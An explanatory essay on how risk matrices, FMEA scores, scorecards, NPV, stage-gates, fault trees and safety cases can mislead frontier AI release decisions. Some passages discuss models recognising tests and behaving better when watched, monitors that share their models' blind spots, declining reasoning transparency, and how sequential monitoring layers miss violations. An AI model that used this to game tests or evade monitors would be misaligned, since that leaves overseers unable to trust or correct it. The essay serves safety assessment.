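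Common minimum thresholds would reduce the advantage a company gains by being less careful. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared floor that is measured the same way at every company, though any company may set a stricter one. They think a common cyber threshold is feasible at OpenAI's High level, because Google DeepMind's threshold describes roughly the same harm in different words. They don't yet see a way to agree on one at OpenAI's Critical level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a floor based on the speed of progress that covers all three companies' definitions. A developer can adopt such a floor alone and invite auditors to check its compliance, but its rivals will face the same limit only when someone can enforce it.

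## Where risk matrices and other scoring tools mislead

In decisions about frontier AI releases, risk matrices and other scoring tools can rank a catastrophic risk below a minor one. Engineering managers know these tools well and can fill them in quickly. The tools also seem to avoid a difficulty with expected values and break-even probabilities, which require numbers that a developer may find hard to estimate or defend. To fill in a scoring tool, a team only has to agree that a risk is "unlikely" or that its severity is 8 out of 10.

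### How a risk matrix can reverse two risks

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a team typically divides each axis into three to eight bands and gives every cell a priority. It then lists the possible accidents, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and places each one in a cell. An invented matrix might look like this:

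| Probability | Loss below 10 | Loss of 10–100 | Loss above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Medium | High | Very high |
| 1–10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Below 1% | Very low | Low | Medium |

Suppose a risk matrix gives a medium rating to a risk with a probability of 0.9% and a loss of 100,000 units, and a very high rating to one with a probability of 11% and a loss of 110 units. The expected loss is 0.009 × 100,000 = 900 units for the first and 0.11 × 110 = 12.1 units for the second. A team that worked in order of rating would start with the second risk, although the first risk's expected loss is about 74 times as large.

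The matrix is also too coarse for the hypothetical release decision, because the break-even thresholds, 0.27% and 3.1%, each fall inside a probability band rather than on a boundary between bands. For a loss of 1,000 units, the matrix rates probabilities of 2% and 5% as equally high, although the developer should stage the release at 2% and hold the model at 5%.

### Cox's results

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. Two people may give the same risk opposite ratings because they have to interpret the categories for themselves.

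Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, works through an example from Cox that uses a matrix from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the small leak medium and the large one high, even though the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one. A matrix may underrate phishing in the same way, since each theft is small but there are very many.

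Cox also found that matrices can do worse than random guessing when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse events tend to be rarer. Consider a matrix that scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each axis into two bands at 0.5, and suppose the two scores always add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 is rated medium, and its likelihood times its severity is 0.09. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, but its product is 0.14. Every medium risk has a product below 0.125 and every low risk has a product of at least 0.125, so the matrix misorders every pair of one medium and one low risk. Tossing a coin would order half of these pairs correctly.

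The frequency and severity of frontier AI risks are probably negatively correlated. Models often make minor mistakes, while catastrophes are rare. Developers also work hardest to prevent the worst failures, which makes those even less frequent.

The top severity band is also a problem because it has no upper limit. A matrix whose top band started at the $1 billion in California's law would put a power cut costing that much in the same band as a pandemic. Adding a higher band helps only if someone can say how large the worst loss could be, which is disputed for frontier AI.

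### A test on blood transfusions

Cox's worst case was theoretical, so Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for it in real data. They used Canadian reports for 1987–1996 to estimate how common 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood were, then rated the infections with categories adapted from Britain's National Health Service. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

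Every infection that the matrix rated medium nevertheless had a higher calculated risk than every infection it rated low. But the matrix was very coarse, as the risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000.

None of the infections fell into the two highest categories, probably because blood services had already reduced the worst dangers. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore generated four more hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real infection rated low had a risk of 10 on the same curve. So reversals are possible with realistic numbers, but they may be less common than Cox's example suggests.

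The result is only mildly reassuring for AI developers because the test covered 12 hazards, used bands that each spanned a factor of ten, and relied on frequency data that nobody has for AI catastrophes. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend that organisations keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

### The case for matrices

Defenders of risk matrices value the discussion more than the rating. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that matrices help a group compare risks consistently and show busy executives where to look. He adds that any tool can rank some risks wrongly, and that it rarely matters whether a risk is third or fourth on a list if both get attention. He thinks most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix on its own.

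This is a good defence of using matrices to screen a long list, but it doesn't apply to a release decision, where the developer has to judge whether a particular risk is acceptable. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that matrices are not effective for understanding absolute risk, and that nobody should use one as the only technique for a high-consequence issue. Talbot also advises rating the worst *credible* outcome, not the worst conceivable one. That works for a hazard like a wet floor, but it is hard to apply to frontier AI because experts disagree about which outcomes are credible.

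A matrix does have one advantage over a capability threshold, because it requires the team to consider both likelihood and severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that the benchmarks in company frameworks do not measure either.

Better rules can prevent some of the errors:

- **Use tenfold bands and add their numbers.** Give 1 point to a probability of 0.1–1% and another for each tenfold increase, and 1 point to a loss of 1–10 and another for each tenfold increase. The first risk in the opening example then scores 1 + 6 = 7 and the second 3 + 3 = 6, which is the right order. Adding works here because the points are logarithms, but one cell still covers a hundredfold range of risk.
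- **Decide how finely to divide the risks before rating them.** A 12% chance of losing 200 units gets a very high rating in the invented matrix. If the team splits it into 15 methods of attack with a 0.8% chance each, every one gets a medium rating, although the total risk is the same.
- **Estimate first and look at the grid afterwards.** The Ministry of Defence cautions that people who know the grid may choose estimates that attract less scrutiny from management.
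- **Show the uncertainty.** Error bars can reveal that a risk might belong in any of several cells.

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers express risk as a score such as "moderate", a matrix in words, a matrix with percentages and sums in euros, or a probability distribution, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Developers must still apply a safety margin, which is hard to do when the estimate is a word. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to present estimates without encouraging "premature closure around simplified risk scores".

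A developer can use a risk matrix to decide which risks to study first. It should then make a scenario-based estimate for every risk that could be severe, wherever the matrix places it, and compare each estimate with the break-even thresholds.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis began in the American military and later spread to car makers and hospitals. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

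Suppose a catastrophic failure scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, and a moderate one scores 4, 5 and 5. Multiplying the scores gives risk priority numbers of 40 and 100, so a team that ranks failures by this number would address the moderate one first.

The mistake is to multiply ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but the scale doesn't specify how much worse, and a catastrophe could be a million times worse than a moderate fault. Krisper explains that ranks give only an order, whereas multiplication needs a scale with real ratios, such as weight or probability. The team could label its worst severity category 30 instead of 10 without changing the order of the categories. The catastrophic failure would then score 30 × 2 × 2 = 120 and come first, so the priorities depend on an arbitrary choice of labels.

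*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the risk priority number (RPN) method "seriously flawed." The method multiplies three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. Only 120 different products are possible, and very different failures can share one. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the product if the other two scores are both 8, but only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

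Engineers have proposed several replacements. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) compares formulas that add the scores or use them as exponents. The car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the product with a lookup table called Action Priority, which gives severity the most weight and detection the least (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). The table below applies these methods to the same two failures and to a third that customers would barely notice. Scores are in the order severity, occurrence, detection.

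| Method | Catastrophic failure (10, 2, 2) | Moderate failure (4, 5, 5) | Barely noticeable failure (2, 2, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Add the scores | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Raise 3 to the power of each score, then add | 59,067 | 567 | 59,067 |
| Occurrence × detection × e^severity | 88,106 | 1,365 | 148 |
| Action Priority | Low | Low | Low |

Only the fourth method puts the three failures in a sensible order. It assumes each additional point of severity makes a failure about 2.7 times as bad. Its inventors chose that figure because it produces the most distinct values, not because they had measured any harm. Ciani and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives fixes every drawback without adding new ones.

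Action Priority corrects some of the worst errors. For example, it separates severity, occurrence and detection scores of 10, 6 and 2 from scores of 2, 6 and 10, which have the same product. But a failure with the lowest occurrence score always gets a low priority, which requires no action, even if the failure threatens lives and nobody could detect it. This default is dangerous for frontier AI, whose worst outcomes may be very unlikely.

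### Two uses of multiplied scores

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested the method in two English hospitals. A team in each hospital analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. The teams described the process accurately, but of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were missed doses. The teams' scores for severity and probability had no statistically significant correlation with those in the incident reports.

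The sample was small, and staff don't report every incident, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence against the scores. The missed doses are more worrying. If experienced staff can overlook a common failure in a familiar process, an AI developer should expect its own list of possible failures to have gaps.

The chip maker NVIDIA uses multiplied scores for AI. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe a company framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

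risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency scores 1 to 4, and each of the other factors scores 0.5 to 2. No factor measures how many people a hazard would harm. A permanent, sudden and undetectable catastrophe with a very low probability scores at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, while a frequent arithmetic error that appears immediately, comes and goes, and is fairly hard to detect could score 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

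In the framework's sample assessment, three controls cut the score for disinformation from 49 to 5. The published scales cannot produce a 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), but this matters little in a template. Simkin and colleagues consider relative levels more useful than exact quantities and note that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models.

Failure mode and effects analysis is still a good way to map a process and find weak points, such as a monitoring alert that nobody is on duty to receive. For a release decision, the developer should keep the list of failures but stop multiplying the scores. It should estimate a probability and a loss for each severe failure, and count detection only to the extent that it reduces the loss. In the invented staged release, catching the flaw reduces the loss from 1,050 units to 50. If the weights were already public, the detection score would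 be the same, but catching the flaw would prevent much less harm.

### Weighted scorecards

A weighted scorecard combines different qualities into one total. Suppose a developer gives usefulness a weight of 40%, reliability 30% and safety 30%, scores each from 0 to 10, and releases any model with a total of at least 7.

| Model | Usefulness | Reliability | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
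| B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |

Model A passes with the worst possible safety score, while the much safer model B fails. Raising the weight of safety to 50% would make model A fail, but a model with perfect scores on everything else could still pass with a safety score of 4.

Scorecards and expected-value calculations both let benefits offset harm, but in an expected-value calculation the penalty grows with the harm. A scorecard's safety score cannot go below 0, so with a weight of 30%, the greatest possible danger lowers a model's total by 3 points, whether it would cause a loss of 1,000 units or a million.

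The remedy is to set a limit on risk and reject any option that exceeds it, whatever its other merits, before comparing the rest. The first step of NVIDIA's framework is similar. It rates a model from 1 to 5 on its use, abilities and autonomy, and takes the highest of the three ratings instead of the average. A model rated 5 needs approval from an independent committee.

Scorecards are useful when every option is acceptable. For example, a developer could use one to decide which vetted organisations get access first, by scoring how much each would benefit and how much the developer would learn from it.

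### Red, amber and green summaries

Managers often reduce a long assessment to a colour for each risk. Suppose the developer in the invented example uses green for a probability below 0.27%, amber up to 3.1% and red above that. These colours match the developer's best choice at each probability, which is an improvement on most matrices. But the experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, so they span all three colours. If the summary uses the average of the highest and lowest estimates, 2.55%, executives see amber and may not learn that the lowest estimate supports releasing the model to everyone and the highest supports holding it.

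Colours also don't show how risks add up. If a model could have any of 20 independent flaws, each with a 0.25% probability and each as harmful as the one in the example, every line of the summary is green. But the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 4.9%, which is red.

A colour summary is a reasonable way to show executives which pages to read first or which investigations are late. To decide whether to release the system, they need the range of estimates for each severe risk, the combined risk, the limit the developer set in advance, and the reasons the experts disagree.

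## Where investment, project and assurance tools mislead

Net present value, stage-gate reviews, fault trees and safety cases can give bad guidance because each depends on an assumption that suits most engineering projects but often fails for a frontier AI system. This can happen even when they avoid the mistake scoring tools make of turning quantities into ranks.

### Net present value

Companies often use net present value to decide whether to fund a project. An analyst forecasts the project's income and costs for each year, reduces later amounts because money now is worth more than money later, and adds everything up:

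NPV = −initial cost + sum over all years t of (income − costs) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ,

where r is the yearly discount rate. The company goes ahead if the total is positive.

The method assumes that the company's own cash flows include everything that matters. That is nearly true of a warehouse, whose owner pays for most of what can go wrong in it, but other people may bear most of the harm from a frontier model. In the invented example, general release of a flawed model loses 1,000 units. Suppose the company would bear only 100 of them, through lawsuits and lost customers, but would collect the whole benefit of 10. Its break-even probability is then

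10 ÷ (10 + 100) = 9.1%,

instead of 0.99%. If p is 5%, the company expects to gain 4.5 units from a general release that costs everyone together 40.5. Staging doesn't remove the difference. If the company also bears a tenth of the damage done during the stage, it does best by holding only when p is above 24%, whereas the public would want it to hold above 3.1%.

The gap grows with the size of the disaster. A company worth 100 units loses 100 whether the total harm is 1,000 or 10,000, so its break-even probability stays at 9.1% while the public's falls to 0.10%. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would accept some expected damage from OpenAI's training runs if the company could easily pay for it and did, but not if the damage could be unlimited. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, wants a stricter rule that lets a company train such models only if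 it can guarantee they won't interfere with other businesses.

Discounting causes a less obvious error. Analysts often use a higher discount rate for risky projects. At 10% a year, a harm of 1,000 units ten years from now counts as 386, and at 20% it counts as 162. An analyst who raises the rate because a model might be dangerous therefore gives less weight to the harm it might cause later.

A now-or-never calculation also leaves out the option value of waiting. In the earlier example of publishing a model's weights, publishing at once was worth 4.95 units, which passes the net-present-value test, but waiting to see whether a flaw appeared was worth 8.96. Tewari notes that this is why research on irreversible investment generally requires more than a positive net present value.

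Net present value is still a good way to choose between two safeguards that give the same protection, or to check whether the company can afford a delay. When deciding whether to release the system, the developer can calculate it twice, once with its own losses and once with everyone's. If the results have opposite signs, the people who profit from the release should not be the only ones deciding.

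### Stage-gate reviews

In a stage-gate process, a project passes through fixed checkpoints, or gates, where managers decide whether to continue it, stop it or send it back for more work. Staged deployment has a similar structure, but its stages limit how many people a flawed model can reach, while gates limit how much of its own money the company risks on a bad product. Managers at a gate typically ask whether the work is finished, on budget and on schedule, and a severely flawed model can meet all three criteria.

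Money already spent also biases the decision. Suppose the developer has spent 6 units on training, and p is 5%. A manager who records holding as a loss of 6 and staged release as a loss of 4.9 will choose staged release. But the 6 units are spent under both options, so the correct comparison is between −6 for holding and −10.9 for staged release.

The sunk-cost error is common. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students whether an airline should spend $1 million on a new plane although a rival's was already faster and cheaper to run. About 85% said yes when the $1 million would complete a $10 million project, compared with about 17% when nothing had been spent before. Stopping is probably harder for executives than for students answering a questionnaire, because executives usually have their reputations at stake.

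Gates also stop few projects. Robert Cooper, the management researcher who popularised the method, complained in a 2008 review that many gates were too weak. He quoted a manager who compared projects to express trains that slow down at stations but never stop before they reach the market. At one company, nobody could cancel a project after the first gate because its expected sales were already in the financial plan. These are anecdotes, but Cooper had no interest in making his own method look bad.

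Passing such a gate is almost no evidence of safety. If the gate stops 2% of flawed models and no sound ones, a pass lowers p only from 5% to 4.9%.

Some evidence points to the same pressure at OpenAI. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, also blames the rush from one launch to the next, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

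OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. The company hoped to train later models from the same base, as thezvi reports, so it did not have to write off the whole investment. Planning for such reuse makes it easier for a developer's managers to stop a release.

In January 1986, a formal review approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger despite known warning signs. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights. Engineers and managers examined the damage each time and accepted it, partly because the shuttle had come back safely. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any previous flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. A seal failed in the cold, and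 all seven crew members died.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, later testified that the company normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening had to prove it was not. The evidence on temperature was also incomplete, because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged seals. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged ones, it found seal damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

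In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance. She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed their rules, so another checkpoint of the same kind might have changed nothing. An AI developer runs the same risk if it treats each near miss as proof that its safeguards are more than adequate.

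Gates are useful because they make named people decide at a set point. For a model release, each gate needs a stopping rule written in advance, a burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, and a safety condition that can stop the project however complete the rest of the work is.

### Fault trees and layered safeguards

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where any one of several failures is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate if they are small. Where all of them must occur together, the analyst multiplies. Three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together with probability

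0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.

AI developers use several safeguards at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes three at OpenAI: training that makes harmful actions less likely, security that limits what a model can reach, and monitoring that detects bad behaviour. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not depend on isolation alone.

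Several layers are better than one, but multiplying their failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. That cause has a probability of 0.001, and the remaining failures have a probability of 0.009 for each safeguard, so the chance that all three fail is

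0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. If people make 100,000 dangerous attempts a year, the first figure predicts one success every ten years, and the second predicts a hundred every year.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that three safeguards all fail | Chance that four all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
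| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 200 |

When safeguards share a weakness, adding a fourth with the same weakness helps almost nothing. A much less reliable safeguard that fails for unrelated reasons would help more. If it failed 10% of the time, it would cut the one-in-a-thousand figure to one in ten thousand.

Nuclear engineers can estimate the shared fraction from decades of records on pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable records, but they can identify several likely common causes:

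- **Similar models.** A monitor built from a model like the one it watches may have the same blind spots. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so this cause may become more important.
- **Written reasoning.** Many monitors and tests depend on what a model writes while it works. A change in training that makes this reasoning less informative weakens all of them. Such a drop has already occurred in Astra-class models, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from three former OpenAI safety researchers.
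- **Recognition of tests.** If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, the developer may overestimate its training, its refusals and its monitors together.
- **Shared software and staff.** One faulty service can disable several controls. OpenAI removed some vulnerable shared services after the break-in. One deadline can also lead the same people to hurry the tests, the isolation and the monitoring.

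Fault trees also assume that parts fail by chance. An attacker looks for the case that every layer misses, and a model that keeps trying to finish its task may do the same. Once an attack succeeds, the attacker can repeat it, so the failure rate from earlier tests no longer applies.

Some safeguards that look like independent layers are steps in a sequence, and a violation gets through if any step misses it. In OpenAI's system, classifiers check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and refer anything suspicious to automated investigators, which see only those referrals. If the classifiers miss 10% of real violations and the investigators wrongly dismiss 10% of the rest, the system misses 19%, rather than the 1% an analyst would calculate by treating the two as independent backups.

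Drawing the tree is still worthwhile because it makes the team ask what each safeguard depends on and look for single failures that would be enough to cause the harm. The team should then report the total for several values of the common-cause fraction, and spend money on separating the existing safeguards before adding more.

### How a safety case works

A safety case argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

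1. The objective states what "safe enough" means. Their example is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
2. The arguments explain why the system meets the objective.
3. The evidence supports each claim in the arguments.
4. The scope states which model, users and safeguards the case covers.

The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and decision-makers use it. The decision-makers should presume that the system is unsafe unless the case convinces them otherwise. In a simple safety case, the developer might argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, using expert judgement to set capability limits and test results to show that the model is below them. The developer might include a margin for a year of better prompts and tools, and would have to write a new case once the model's capabilities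 exceeded that margin.

Anthropic said in 2024 that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A long argument can be less reliable than it seems to someone who checks it one step at a time. If it depends on ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰), assuming their errors are independent. If any of them is false, the case no longer shows that the system is safe, though the system may still be safe.

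### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

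The documentation covers the model's training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends penalising models that exploit faults in their training tasks, storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and tracking whether models recognise tests. It also advises developers not to show automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide that reasoning.

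卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team must answer it. The research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new discovery, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the case, the company must have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on that case. By November, OpenAI also required an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent, according to Raj.

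These guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A safety case for training may depend on OpenAI's rule that frontier models train without live internet access. Customers connect the same model to the internet, so a reviewer who used that case to support public release would be relying on a safeguard that no longer applies.

### Objections to safety cases

The engineer Nancy Leveson made the best-known criticism of safety cases, that they invite confirmation bias, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them and explain away the rest. She argues that engineers already try to convince themselves that their designs are safe, so safety specialists add most when they try to show that the designs are unsafe.

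A British Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, even though the Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

OpenAI's dissent report directly answers Leveson's objection, but it depends on people willing to write a damaging one. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni shortly after it published the guidelines. Wang had co-led the company's safety-case programme. The three say their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety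 researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Even if OpenAI is right about the reasons, a developer should check whether staff feel safe enough to write critical reports.

Outside reviewers are less exposed to this pressure. In November, OpenAI hired four organisations to examine its models and safeguards alongside its own safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts is much weaker evidence if the reasoning would not be detectable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but considers it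 less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Unknown hazards are harder to address because a case can cover only the dangers that somebody listed. An honest case for OpenAI's long-running model would have missed the failures that appeared only in internal use. thezvi raises the same worry about the September guidelines and doubts that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it, which would at least reveal new hazards sooner.

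In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support the use of safety cases for AI but think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the substance. In aviation, a safety case follows a system from its first design to its retirement. Most published work on AI safety cases concerns the moment of deployment, when a developer argues that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

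OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they apply before deployment. But Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate case for each phase, because choices in one phase affect the risks in another.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is a fair description of good practice, but it doesn't show that a company under commercial pressure will follow it.

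Feakins and colleagues also oppose a proposal to review each safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They point out that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but not a reason to reject Leveson's point that somebody should be trying to prove the system unsafe.

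Buhl and colleagues give the most practical defence of safety cases, which is that requiring a developer to write down its whole argument gives reviewers something specific to attack, whereas a collection of good test results leaves the reasoning unstated. They concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Such evidence is hard to get because the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare. A safety case is therefore most useful for exposing an argument to criticism, and its approval should not count as a measurement of risk.

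### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives any of these documents can ask:

- Whose losses does the calculation include, and how large a loss could the company actually pay for?
- What could the developer learn by waiting, and would it act on what it learned?
- Which result would have stopped the project at this gate, and when did the gate last stop one?
- What do the safeguards have in common, and how does the total risk change if a tenth or half of their failures share a cause?
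- Which version of the model, which users and which safeguards does the safety case cover, and has any of them changed?
- Who tried to show that the system was unsafe, what did they find, and who could have overruled them?
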